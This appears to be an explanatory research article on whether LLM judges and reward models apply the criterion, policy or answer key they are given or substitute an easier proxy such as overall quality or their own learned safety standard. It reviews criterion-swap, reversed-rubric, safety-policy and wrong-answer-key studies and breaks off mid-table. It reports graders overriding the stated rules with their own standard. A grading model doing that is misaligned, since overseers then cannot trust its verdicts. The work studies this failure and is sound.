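# Do LLM judges and reward models answer the question they are asked?

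## What does it mean for a grader to answer an easier question?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade an AI system's response or to pick the better of two responses. A reward model is trained on preference data, usually records of which of two responses people preferred, to score new responses. Both are graders, and both do work that human raters would otherwise do.

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no answer key that a program could compare with the response. Developers therefore often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each state a single requirement and usually carry a weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published about 110,000 questions with such rubrics in *RubricHub*. One question comes from a patient whose foot turns red after ankle surgery. Its rubric gives 10 points for listing the warning signs that call for urgent care and 5 for explaining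 that physical therapy will improve the circulation. For each criterion, the grader outputs a verdict of "met" or "not met". Code can decide some criteria, such as a word limit, and an LLM judge decides the rest.

Researchers use these verdicts to compare models and to train them. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models on 649 Chinese legal questions, using 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. Li and colleagues first used verdicts to select training examples, sampling six candidate answers to a question and keeping the best one if its score passed 0.6. They then used the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high score.

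All of this depends on the grader applying the criterion as written. A grader could instead answer a simpler question, such as whether the response seems useful. Useful responses tend to meet most criteria, so such a grader would be right most of the time.

### The instruction on undesirable criteria

Most criteria describe something a response ought to do, but some describe a fault and carry negative points. Meeting one of these undesirable criteria makes a response worse. Li and colleagues address this in their prompt by instructing the judge to return whether the response meets the criterion, "and not whether the response is good or not".

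In their example, a user asks whether smoking is good for you, and the assistant replies that it is bad. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The assistant did give accurate information, so the right verdict is "not met". A judge that only assessed whether the reply was good would return "met", and the reply would lose points for a fault it does not have.

The damage is easy to work out. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, turn verdicts into a score by a convention that they take from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions:

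score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Negative weights count only in the numerator of the score. Suppose the smoking question has two criteria, one worth +10 for stating that smoking harms health and one worth −8 for failing to give accurate information. The good reply should score 10/10, or 1, but if the judge wrongly marks the negative criterion "met", it scores 2/10, or 0.2. A reply that recommends smoking should score −8/10, or −0.8, but if the judge wrongly marks the negative criterion "not met", it scores 0. Together, these errors shrink the gap between a correct answer and a dangerous one from 1.8 to 0.2, even though the judge graded the positive criterion correctly both times.

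Chen and colleagues put a similar warning in their judge's prompt. In their example, an employee dismissed for no reason gets sensible advice to collect evidence and consult labour arbitration or a lawyer. The judge must mark the undesirable criterion "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information" as not met.

These warnings show that prompt writers expect the mistake, but they don't measure it. Results from Li and colleagues hint at the harm it may do. A model they trained with only positive criteria scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2 when they added negative ones. They attribute the lower score to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria, and describe the effect as noise. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what kind of error the grader made. A judge that grades overall quality would do badly on negative criteria, and so would a judge that mishandles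 the negation in a phrase like "fails to give". Only the second error is at all well described as noise, because a judge that grades overall quality is wrong in a predictable direction.

### Attribute substitution and halo in human judgment

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named attribute substitution. In their definition, repeated in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), a person sets out to assess one attribute of an object (the target attribute) but substitutes a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

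Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a strict test of the idea in 1973. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, tidy and rather dull, liked science fiction and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many graduate students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told this group that the sketch was based on personality tests of dubious validity, taken when Tom was in high school. Anyone who discounts the sketch for that reason should rely on the sizes of the fields instead.

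The experimenters had also written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the smaller fields. The correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −.65. Rankings by probability should therefore have tended to be the opposite of rankings by resemblance, but the two were almost identical, with a correlation of .97.

The .97 correlation with similarity in the Tom W. study is informative because the correlation with base rates was −.65. In a later study, participants judged the home team's chances in 20 basketball games and then rated the strength of the teams, and the two sets of answers correlated at .99. But stronger teams do win more often, and Kahneman concedes that it is not unreasonable to read a question about the outcome of a game as one about relative strength. The high correlation is therefore consistent with both substitution and a sensible reading of the question. The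 Tom W. study could distinguish between these explanations because the experimenters had designed it so that similarity and base rates favored different answers.

Kahneman also considers the more general objection that respondents answered the question as they understood it. He thinks this is unlikely, because educated people can hardly take probability to mean similarity. He says they know what the question is and "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". In his other well-known case, participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That ranking must be wrong, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts. Among participants who ranked by resemblance instead, 85% gave the same order, which is reasonable for that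 question.

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a related effect called halo, in which a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at .51 with those for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men on general ability for officer work and on flying ability, the two ratings correlated at .67 on average. These correlations do not prove halo by themselves, since some good qualities really do go together, though the figure for physique is the hardest to explain that way.

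Halo and substitution can occur together, but they are different. Under halo, a general impression affects a rating of leadership, but the rating may still contain a good deal of information about leadership. Substitution means that a single verdict matches the answer to another question when that answer conflicts with the answer to the question asked.

### A definition for graders

The design of the Tom W. experiment can be applied to language models without the psychological account's assumptions about intuitions, effort and a failure to notice the substitution. The test needs a criterion and a proxy question, which is the easier question that the grader may be answering, such as "is this response useful?". It also needs responses for which both answers are known. The answer to the criterion comes from a literal check, in which code or a careful reader decides whether the response meets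 the criterion exactly as worded.

A grader substitutes a proxy question for the criterion when its verdict follows the proxy answer on responses where the two give different answers. Such a grader errs clearly more often on these responses than on equally difficult ones where the two answers agree. The comparison is necessary because the verdict can only be "met" or "not met", so any error on a response where the answers differ will match the proxy answer, whatever caused it.

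To say that a grader answers an easier question is to make a claim about its behaviour, which a test can refute. Each such claim concerns a particular proxy question, so evidence that a judge does not follow usefulness is not evidence that it does not follow length. The claim can also be partly true, since a grader may follow the proxy answer on a third of the responses where the two conflict and the criterion on the rest. The word "easier" comes from the human case, but a proxy question would still count if it took a model more computation than the criterion.

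Many reward models score a response without any written criterion, so the question they are supposed to answer has to come from the people who use the scores. If a developer uses the score to select correct answers, the criterion is correctness. It is then a case of substitution if the score follows confident tone when tone and correctness conflict.

### Why agreement cannot settle the matter

People usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels and reporting how often they match. Suppose the labels are correct, and that judging by usefulness gives the same verdict as judging by the criterion on 90 of 100 responses. A grader that judges only usefulness will match 90 labels, and so will a grader that applies the criterion but makes random errors on 10 responses.

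| Grader | Errors on the 90 responses where the answers coincide | Errors on the 10 where they conflict | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only usefulness | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Applies the criterion, with random slips | about 9 | about 1 | about 90% |

The graders have the same totals but make their errors in different places. A four-cell test, which crosses the literal answer with the proxy answer, relies on this difference. If the human labels also followed usefulness, the first grader would reach 100%.

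Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, does not help detect this substitution either. If 60 of the 100 responses meet the criterion, and the ten conflicts are split evenly between useful responses that fail it and useless ones that meet it, chance agreement is 52%. The grader that judges only usefulness then has a kappa of (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. Li and colleagues compared human and LLM verdicts on 940 criteria and found kappas between 0.74 and 0.80 for their three larger judges. A grader that ignores the criterion altogether can have a kappa in this range, though this is not evidence that those judges do so.

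Where agreement is lower, it is unclear how the disagreements are distributed. Chen and colleagues had three legal experts grade six models' responses to 50 questions, and their judge matched the experts on 79.36% of the individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. The roughly one in five verdicts that differed could be scattered across the criteria or concentrated on those where a well-written answer fails a specific requirement. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases.

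Agreement among several judges is not enough either. Chen and colleagues reran their ranking of 18 models with three other judges, and each put at least 98.69% of the pairs of models in the same order as the original judge. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one model's quirks, but weaker evidence that the judges apply the criteria, because judges answering the same proxy question would also agree. Plesner and colleagues compare each grader separately with three frontier models from different vendors and average the results, and they also caution that the judges may share biases.

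### Other reasons for a wrong verdict

Some wrong verdicts change when the judge is run again on the same response. These errors should be equally common on conflicting and non-conflicting responses, unless the conflicting ones are also harder to judge, so the comparison has to hold difficulty constant. Chen and colleagues set their judge's temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. This makes verdicts more repeatable, but a grader can still consistently answer the wrong question.

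Position effects arise when a judge compares two responses and favours one for its place in the prompt. Swapping the order exposes them. They are not substitution, because the place of a response does not answer any question about its content. Kahneman's definition of substitution in people similarly excludes anchoring, the influence of a value that a person happens to have in mind. Plesner and colleagues, citing a survey of LLM judges, list position together with length, the phrasing of the prompt and a judge's preference for its own outputs. Length differs from position because "Which response is longer?" is a question about the responses, so a verdict that follows length against the criterion fits the definition of substitution.

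A grader can also apply the right criterion but lack the knowledge to decide whether a response meets it. One question in Chen and colleagues' benchmark concerns a car that serves as security for several debts. One of its criteria is whether the response cites Article 456 of the Chinese Civil Code, which anyone can check by reading the response. But deciding whether a response "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information" requires knowing the law, and a judge that doesn't know it will miss errors. Such a judge may have to rely on how competent the answer looks, and its verdicts would then be the same as if it knew the law but judged appearance instead. Telling the two cases apart takes an extra step, such as asking the judge the legal question on its own or giving it the correct answer.

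Finally, the grader may have read an ambiguous criterion differently from how its author intended. Li and colleagues give the example of a criterion requiring a response to mention the unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects of iron supplements, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". The response mentions only cramps, so a strict reader could mark it down for naming none of the three. Li and colleagues tell their judge that the listed effects are only examples, so the response passes. Chen and colleagues make the same exception, but they also tell their judge to mark a criterion as not met when the response is too general, or when matching it to the criterion would take several steps of inference. One response could therefore pass under the first set of instructions and fail under the second, even though both judges applied the criterion. A literal check can count a verdict as a departure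 from the criterion only once the criterion's meaning is settled, so a case where careful readers still disagree about the wording should not count as substitution.

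## Does the verdict change when the criterion changes?

It can be hard to find responses on which the criterion and the proxy question conflict, but a researcher can create the conflict by keeping a response fixed and swapping its criterion for one with the opposite answer. The right verdict then reverses, while the answer to a proxy question such as "is this response useful?" stays the same because it depends only on the response. A grader that follows the proxy answer will give the same verdict both times, so one of its verdicts will be wrong.

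Researchers can test a grader by changing the criterion, without knowing the proxy question in advance, because the answer to any question about the response alone stays the same. For the same reason, they can't tell from a failure which question the grader was answering, or whether it was answering one at all. Criterion sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change, also needs a control, because a grader that chose between two verdicts at random would change about half of them. Researchers therefore check that verdicts change in the right direction. They also measure invariance, which is whether verdicts stay the same when the criterion is reworded without changing its meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses the complementary design, which keeps the criterion fixed and edits the response.

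### Criteria for and against general quality

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write pairs of responses, with two criteria for each pair that favor different responses. In one pair, both responses begin an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first covers nutrition and history, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first wins under a criterion about nutritional facts, and the second wins under one about economic impact.

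Without a criterion, the models picked the labelled winner about half the time, as they should. With one, GPT-4 Turbo picked it 90.1% of the time, Llama 3 70B Instruct 92.5% and the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct 85.0%. Preference Bench, an existing test set, also supplies a criterion with every pair. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% there without the criterion and 86.0% with it, so a judge could do well on that test without reading the criterion.

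Both criteria in the pizza example describe something good about an essay. Pitis and colleagues also tried a criterion that opposes quality, telling the model that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A judge that applied this criterion would disagree with most of the original labels. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the labels on Preference Bench fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, although a complete reversal of its verdicts would have lowered it to about 15%. Llama 3 8B Instruct's agreement barely changed, from 88.3% to 86.5%.

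So the same small model usually followed the criterion when choosing between two good qualities, but kept its old preference when the criterion opposed quality. This is close to substitution as defined above, with "which response is better?" as the proxy question. A judge can therefore pass a criterion swap and still fail when the criterion conflicts with its general preference for good answers.

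### Criterion families

*When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (Uyar, 2026) makes the swap stricter by adding paraphrases. Each criterion family has one task, two candidate responses and four versions of the criterion. The base criterion makes one candidate the winner. Two paraphrases keep its meaning and therefore its winner, and a counterfactual criterion makes the other candidate the winner.

The judge compares the candidates under each version twice, once in each order, with the labels A and B. Uyar does not ask for a written explanation but takes the probability that the model assigns to each label as its answer, and averages over the two orders:

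S(candidate) = ½ × [log p(its label when it comes first) + log p(its label when it comes second)]

The candidate with the higher S wins, and a tie counts as an error. Four measures summarise the results:

- base accuracy = (families with the base verdict right) / (all families)
- group criterion fidelity = (families with all four verdicts right) / (all families)
- sensitivity = (families with the base and counterfactual verdicts right) / (families with the base verdict right)
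- invariance = (families with the base and both paraphrase verdicts right) / (families with the base verdict right)

The main task, BioRubric, uses pairs of two-sentence biographies of the same person. The two biographies share a fact about the person's occupation and differ in one other fact. For the writer Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography lists happiness as a field of work and the other lists management. The base rubric puts more weight on happiness, and the counterfactual rubric puts more on management. Both biographies are true, so only the rubric determines which one should win. Uyar also ran a task with swapped answer keys. Base accuracy on that task was perfect under the standard prompt, and group criterion fidelity was at most 0.028 lower.

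The judges were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models from 2024. Each graded 600 BioRubric families under a standard prompt, and again under a strict prompt with a more forceful instruction to follow the criterion.

| Judge and prompt | Base accuracy | Group criterion fidelity | Sensitivity | Invariance | Share of verdicts that differ between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
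| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.740 | 0.896 | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, strict | 0.863 | 0.670 | 0.849 | 0.927 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.429 | 0.775 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict | 0.577 | 0.132 | 0.399 | 0.676 | 0.998 |

Uyar's main evidence is the gap between base accuracy and group criterion fidelity (the first two columns), which is 0.285 for Qwen and 0.510 for Llama under the standard prompt. Some of that gap is expected, because group criterion fidelity requires four right verdicts and base accuracy only one. A judge that applied every criterion but erred at random on 21.7% of them, Qwen's base error rate, would get all four right in 0.783⁴, or about 38%, of families. Qwen did better, at 49.8%. For Llama, the same calculation gives 28%, but it got only 21.7%.

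Sensitivity is more informative. Both judges failed more often when the rubric's meaning changed than when only its wording did, even though invariance requires two more correct verdicts and sensitivity only one. Uyar calls this underreaction. But Qwen's sensitivity of 0.740 is close to its base accuracy of 0.783. The counterfactual rubric is a new problem of the same kind, so a judge that made random errors, with no tendency to repeat its first choice, would get it right about as often as the base problem. Invariance could be high simply because judges make nearly the same mistakes on nearly identical prompts.

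Llama's sensitivity of 0.429 is far below its base accuracy of 0.727, and random errors cannot easily explain the gap. A judge that favoured one biography regardless of the rubric would produce this pattern. The counterfactual rubrics are unlikely to be harder, because they differ from the base rubrics only in which fact has more weight.

### The order of the answers

Uyar attributes most of the failures examined to the order of the answers, and does not conclude that the judges preferred their own standards to the rubric. Llama's verdicts differed between the two orders in 94% of cases, and under the standard prompt it chose the first biography 92% of the time. Uyar examined 50 failed families from each judge under this prompt and attributed 34 of Qwen's failures and 36 of Llama's to order. Only 15 of Qwen's and 3 of Llama's were genuine failures to follow the criterion, and the rest were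 ties.

The audit labels most of the large failures as order effects. Order effects are not substitution, so these failures would fall outside the definition. But the audit uses that label for any family where the judge's verdicts differed between orders, even if the judge also leaned towards the wrong biography. Averaging over both orders cancels any constant advantage for first place, because each biography comes first once, so something else must have made the averaged verdict wrong. That could be an order effect that varies from case to case or a lean towards one biography, and the audit cannot distinguish them.

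Order explains some of Qwen's failures but not all of them. In the 184 of 600 families where its verdicts did not depend on order under any version of the rubric, the gap between base accuracy and group criterion fidelity was still 0.217, compared with 0.285 overall. This partial check is impossible for Llama, whose verdicts were stable in only one family.

The strict prompt raised Qwen's group criterion fidelity from 0.498 to 0.670 but lowered Llama's from 0.217 to 0.132. It also made the order problem worse for Llama, which picked the first biography 99.4% of the time. For models of this size, telling the judge more firmly to follow the criterion does not reliably help.

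Response order may also help explain why the Llama 3 8B model tested by Pitis and colleagues looked so much better than its close relative here. They had it score each response separately and then compared the scores, so neither response came first. Their pairs were also easier, because they designed them to leave little doubt about the winner. Separate scoring does not remove all position effects, though. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges also favour score options at particular positions in a rubric's list.

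### Reversed rubrics

With most rubrics, the judge decides whether a single response meets a criterion, not which of two responses is better. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran three experiments on single-response verdicts, mostly with criteria that clinicians wrote for HealthBench. The judge in all three was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

In the first experiment, the judge graded responses from four other models. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a small text classifier to predict the verdicts from the criteria alone, without the conversation or the response. They report a balanced accuracy between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%. The classifier also beat chance on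 about 2,500 criteria for research questions.

A perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable too, so the classifier's success does not show that the judge was hardly using the response. Some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most medical answers advise seeing a doctor, for example, but few give the exact starting dose of a second-line drug. Words such as "fail" and "not" were also more common in criteria that the judge marked as not met, but undesirable criteria often contain such words, and a good response should not meet those criteria. The classifier would show a fault in the judge only if it predicted the judge's verdicts better than it predicted correct ones.

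Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the association, and designed the other two experiments to deal with this. In one, they kept the criterion the same and changed the response. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to meet each criterion and one to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 186 of 493 pairs, or 37.7%. It gave both responses the same verdict in 219 pairs, and in the other 88 it passed the bad response and failed the good one.

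A judge that relied only on the criterion's wording would give both responses the same verdict, so it could not produce those 88 reversals. Random variation could, since the study's stated temperature for all model queries was 1, at which a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Faulty responses from Mistral-7B could also produce them. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they accept that errors in constructing the responses may have contributed. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how many of the 307 failures came from unstable verdicts.

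In the last experiment, the criterion swap, Mistral-7B reversed the criteria for 1,000 conversations. The judge graded the same Gemma and Llama responses under both the original and the reversed criteria.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma responses | Llama responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| Neither met | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |
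| Both met | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure, which gives failure rates of 83.2% and 67.8%. This assumes that each response meets either a criterion or its reversal, but not both. A response that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "advises the patient to stop taking ibuprofen" nor "advises the patient to keep taking ibuprofen", so the right verdict is "not met" both times. This pair would still pass a manual check that the criterion's meaning was reversed.

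Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were of this kind. The judge rarely found that a response met both a criterion and its opposite, which would be a clear contradiction. The low reversal rates may therefore be due in large part to responses from small models that left out what the criteria were about. That would also fit the large difference between the Gemma and Llama responses, which the same judge graded.

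None of this shows that the judge applied the criterion. A judge that rated overall quality instead would also mark a poor response "not met" under both criteria. A general tendency to answer "not met" could produce the same result. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking each response literally against both versions of its criterion. BioRubric avoids this problem because the judge must choose one of the two biographies.

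### Several criteria for the same pair

Researchers can also keep existing criteria and look for responses on which they disagree. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this for judges that take images as well as text. Its benchmark has 425 prompts, each with two responses. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time, with three students per item, and the researchers kept only labels on which the students broadly agreed. Five criteria cover open-ended tasks such as describing a picture, and five others cover reasoning problems. On 315 of the prompts, at least two criteria favour different responses. For example, one solution may explore more alternatives while the other is more concise.

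The judge also applies one criterion at a time. Besides ordinary accuracy, Xiong and colleagues report three measures:

- pluralistic accuracy = (prompts with the right verdict on every criterion) / (all prompts)
- trade-off sensitivity = (prompts where the judge picks different winners for at least one pair of conflicting criteria) / (prompts with a conflict)
- conflict matching rate = (pairs of conflicting criteria with both verdicts right) / (all pairs of conflicting criteria)

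A judge that always picked the response it considered better overall would score zero on trade-off sensitivity and conflict matching. Random picks would match 25% of conflicts.

On open-ended tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy of 25 judges, getting every criterion right on 32.8% of prompts. This low score is about what we would expect if errors on different criteria were independent. The prompts have 3.3 criteria on average, and a judge that is right 69.7% of the time on each would get all of them right on roughly 30% of prompts.

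The conflict matching rate is a better sign of substitution. If a judge's errors on two criteria were independent, the rate would be roughly the square of the judge's accuracy. A much lower rate suggests that one overall preference is influencing both verdicts. The comparison is approximate because accuracy also covers criteria that do not conflict.

| Judge, open-ended tasks | Accuracy per criterion | Matching rate if errors were independent | Actual conflict matching rate | Trade-off sensitivity |
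|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 49% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 48% | 44.9% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 45% | 42.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 47% | 38.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 30% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 30% | 8.4% | 16.5% |

The four proprietary judges match 3 to 8 points fewer conflicts than their accuracy predicts, which suggests a modest pull towards one overall preference. On reasoning tasks, o4-mini matches 65.8% of conflicts, about the 65% its accuracy predicts. The two small judges behave differently. On more than 83% of the prompts with a conflict, UnifiedReward-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further as a judge, made the same choice under conflicting criteria. This doesn't show in its accuracy, which at 55.2% is slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

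Training a model as a judge does not always have this effect. For R1-Reward, another judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trade-off sensitivity rose from 36.1% to 45.6% on open-ended tasks but fell from 66.1% to 62.4% on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues attribute the weak results to training on overall preferences. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains on stated principles instead.

Some of the errors occur because a judge's verdict changes from run to run. When Xiong and colleagues ran o4-mini repeatedly and took a majority vote on each criterion, its pluralistic accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended tasks and from 53.2% to 57.9% on reasoning. Other judges improved less consistently.

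Substitution may also be more common than it looks, because Xiong and colleagues dropped every pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. In those pairs, one response most obviously looks better, and a general impression should most strongly influence judgments on separate criteria. However, criteria such as "clarity" and "creativity" leave room for reasonable disagreement, so not every departure from the human labels is an error.

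### Criterion swaps on judges of 2026

The strongest evidence that judges respond to the criterion comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). In this study, judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. A strict version of the policy uses phrases such as "must not" and "any violation". A lenient version covers the same risks but uses "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

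Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts on 200 records, depending on the judge. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest of the five judges and the newest in any of these experiments, changed 59% of its verdicts. Across all five, 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected, so the judges were not ignoring the policy.

Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent, and compared the resulting changes in verdicts with those from rerunning an identical prompt. For the four smaller judges, rewording changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the rerun level. For GPT-5.6-sol, it changed no more than rerunning did. Rearranging the policy's sentences, for example from active to passive voice, changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, the most in any single case. Moving the policy's exceptions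 to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these figures, the meaningful change had a much larger effect than rewording on every judge, although Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

They still classify GPT-5.6-sol as fragile, because 31% of the verdicts it changed under an equivalent policy were on clear-cut cases. But rewording the policy changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the prompt did, so the changes look more like ordinary variation between runs than sensitivity to wording.

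Passing this test does not rule out substitution. A judge could rate how bad the agent's behaviour seems, regardless of what the policy covers, and raise its threshold when the policy sounds lenient. Its verdicts would then change only in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues tallied the changes by direction but did not check whether each new verdict was right. A harder test would change the policy so that some behaviours count as safer and others as less safe at the same time.

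Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, ran such a test on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judges decided whether users' requests were safe. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even a request for neutral information about a sensitive topic, such as self-harm support services, was unsafe. Annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the right verdict under each policy was known.

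The altered policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on 779 requests in four languages, but they changed about 5% on average. The judges were about as accurate with no policy in the prompt as with the original policy. The proxy question is plausibly whether the request is unsafe by the standard the model learned in training. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem because the usual policy and the learned standard mostly agree.

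Alloula and colleagues then tested whether the judges had misunderstood the policies. They kept the same rules but removed every reference to safety, and asked the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2". The rate of changed verdicts more than doubled. On the multilingual requests, average accuracy under the policy with opposing changes rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, about the same as under the original policy. The judges could evidently apply the rules better than they did when asked about safety.

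The neutral labels did not always help. When judges used them to grade model responses to those requests under the policy that banned neutral information, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. Judges can therefore change more of their verdicts without becoming more accurate.

Another test used an absurd policy that counted any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges scored above 95% on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. Most also followed the policy on dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport, and labelled them safe. The Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of these requests wrong. Developers may want some of this resistance, since an attacker could try to redefine dangerous requests as safe. But a company that writes its own policy would get some verdicts that don't follow it.

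The two studies are compatible. Weng and colleagues moved the threshold of a policy that otherwise matched what the models had learned, and deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where a small shift can change the verdict. Alloula and colleagues reversed particular judgments that the models had learned to make. Their results resemble those of Llama 3 8B in 2024, which followed criteria about nutrition and economics but not a request to reward bad answers. Judges also differ in how much they respond to new policies. GPT-5.2 was among the most responsive and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. How well a judge agreed with human labels did not predict how well it adapted.

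## Does a grader follow an answer key it disagrees with?

When a question has a short factual answer, evaluators usually give the judge a reference answer, or key, and ask whether the response matches it. The judge may find it easier to decide whether the response is true, based on what it learned in training. Both questions have the same answer when the key is right, so only a wrong key can show which one the judge is answering. Uyar's two small judges followed swapped keys almost perfectly when comparing two candidates, but many larger judges fail to follow them when grading one answer at a time.

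### Swapped answer keys

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges wrong answer keys for about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (largely "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). Some wrong keys were random answers of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the key for a question about the best goalkeeper at a World Cup was the name of someone who was not a footballer. Others were plausible mistakes that GPT-5 wrote, such as saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers when the original key was "volcanoes". The researchers kept a plausible key only if none of the 13 judges accepted it as correct.

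GPT-4o then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one giving the original key and one giving the wrong key. Grading each answer against each key makes four pairings. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, the original key is Shere Khan and the random wrong key is Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Key | Answer | Matches the key? | True? | GPT-4o's accuracy on such pairings |
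|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Yes | Yes | 94.5% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | No | No | 98.5% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | No | Yes | 91.7% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Yes | No | 26.8% |

The last column covers all the NQ-Open questions with random keys. GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of the false answers that matched a wrong key, although checking whether two names match is no harder when both are wrong. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, before marking the answer incorrect.

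The next table gives accuracy on SciQ with the original keys, averaged over the two answers, and the number of points each judge lost when the keys were wrong.

| Judge | SciQ, original keys | Fall with random keys: SciQ | NQ-Open | PopQA | Fall with plausible keys: SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 41.1 | 27.2 | 13.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 48.7 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
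| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 59.8 | 33.4 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 41.1 | 27.6 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 48.0 | 30.8 | 19.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 57.6 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 49.3 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 42.3 | 23.7 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3 | 28.9 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 13.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
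| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 40.0 | 14.6 | 3.4 | 10.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the judges lost substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Llama-3.3-70B lost the most, so size alone did not help. Training a model to reason before it answers may help, as the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version. Most of the judges that failed badly date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

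### Match, truth, or both

A judge that checked only whether the answer was true would misgrade both the true and the false answer when the key is wrong. It would accept the true answer, which contradicts the key, and reject the false answer, which matches it. The results for SciQ with random keys show that few judges grade only on truth.

| Judge | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the false answer that matches the key |
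|---|---|---|
| A judge that follows only the key | 0% | 100% |
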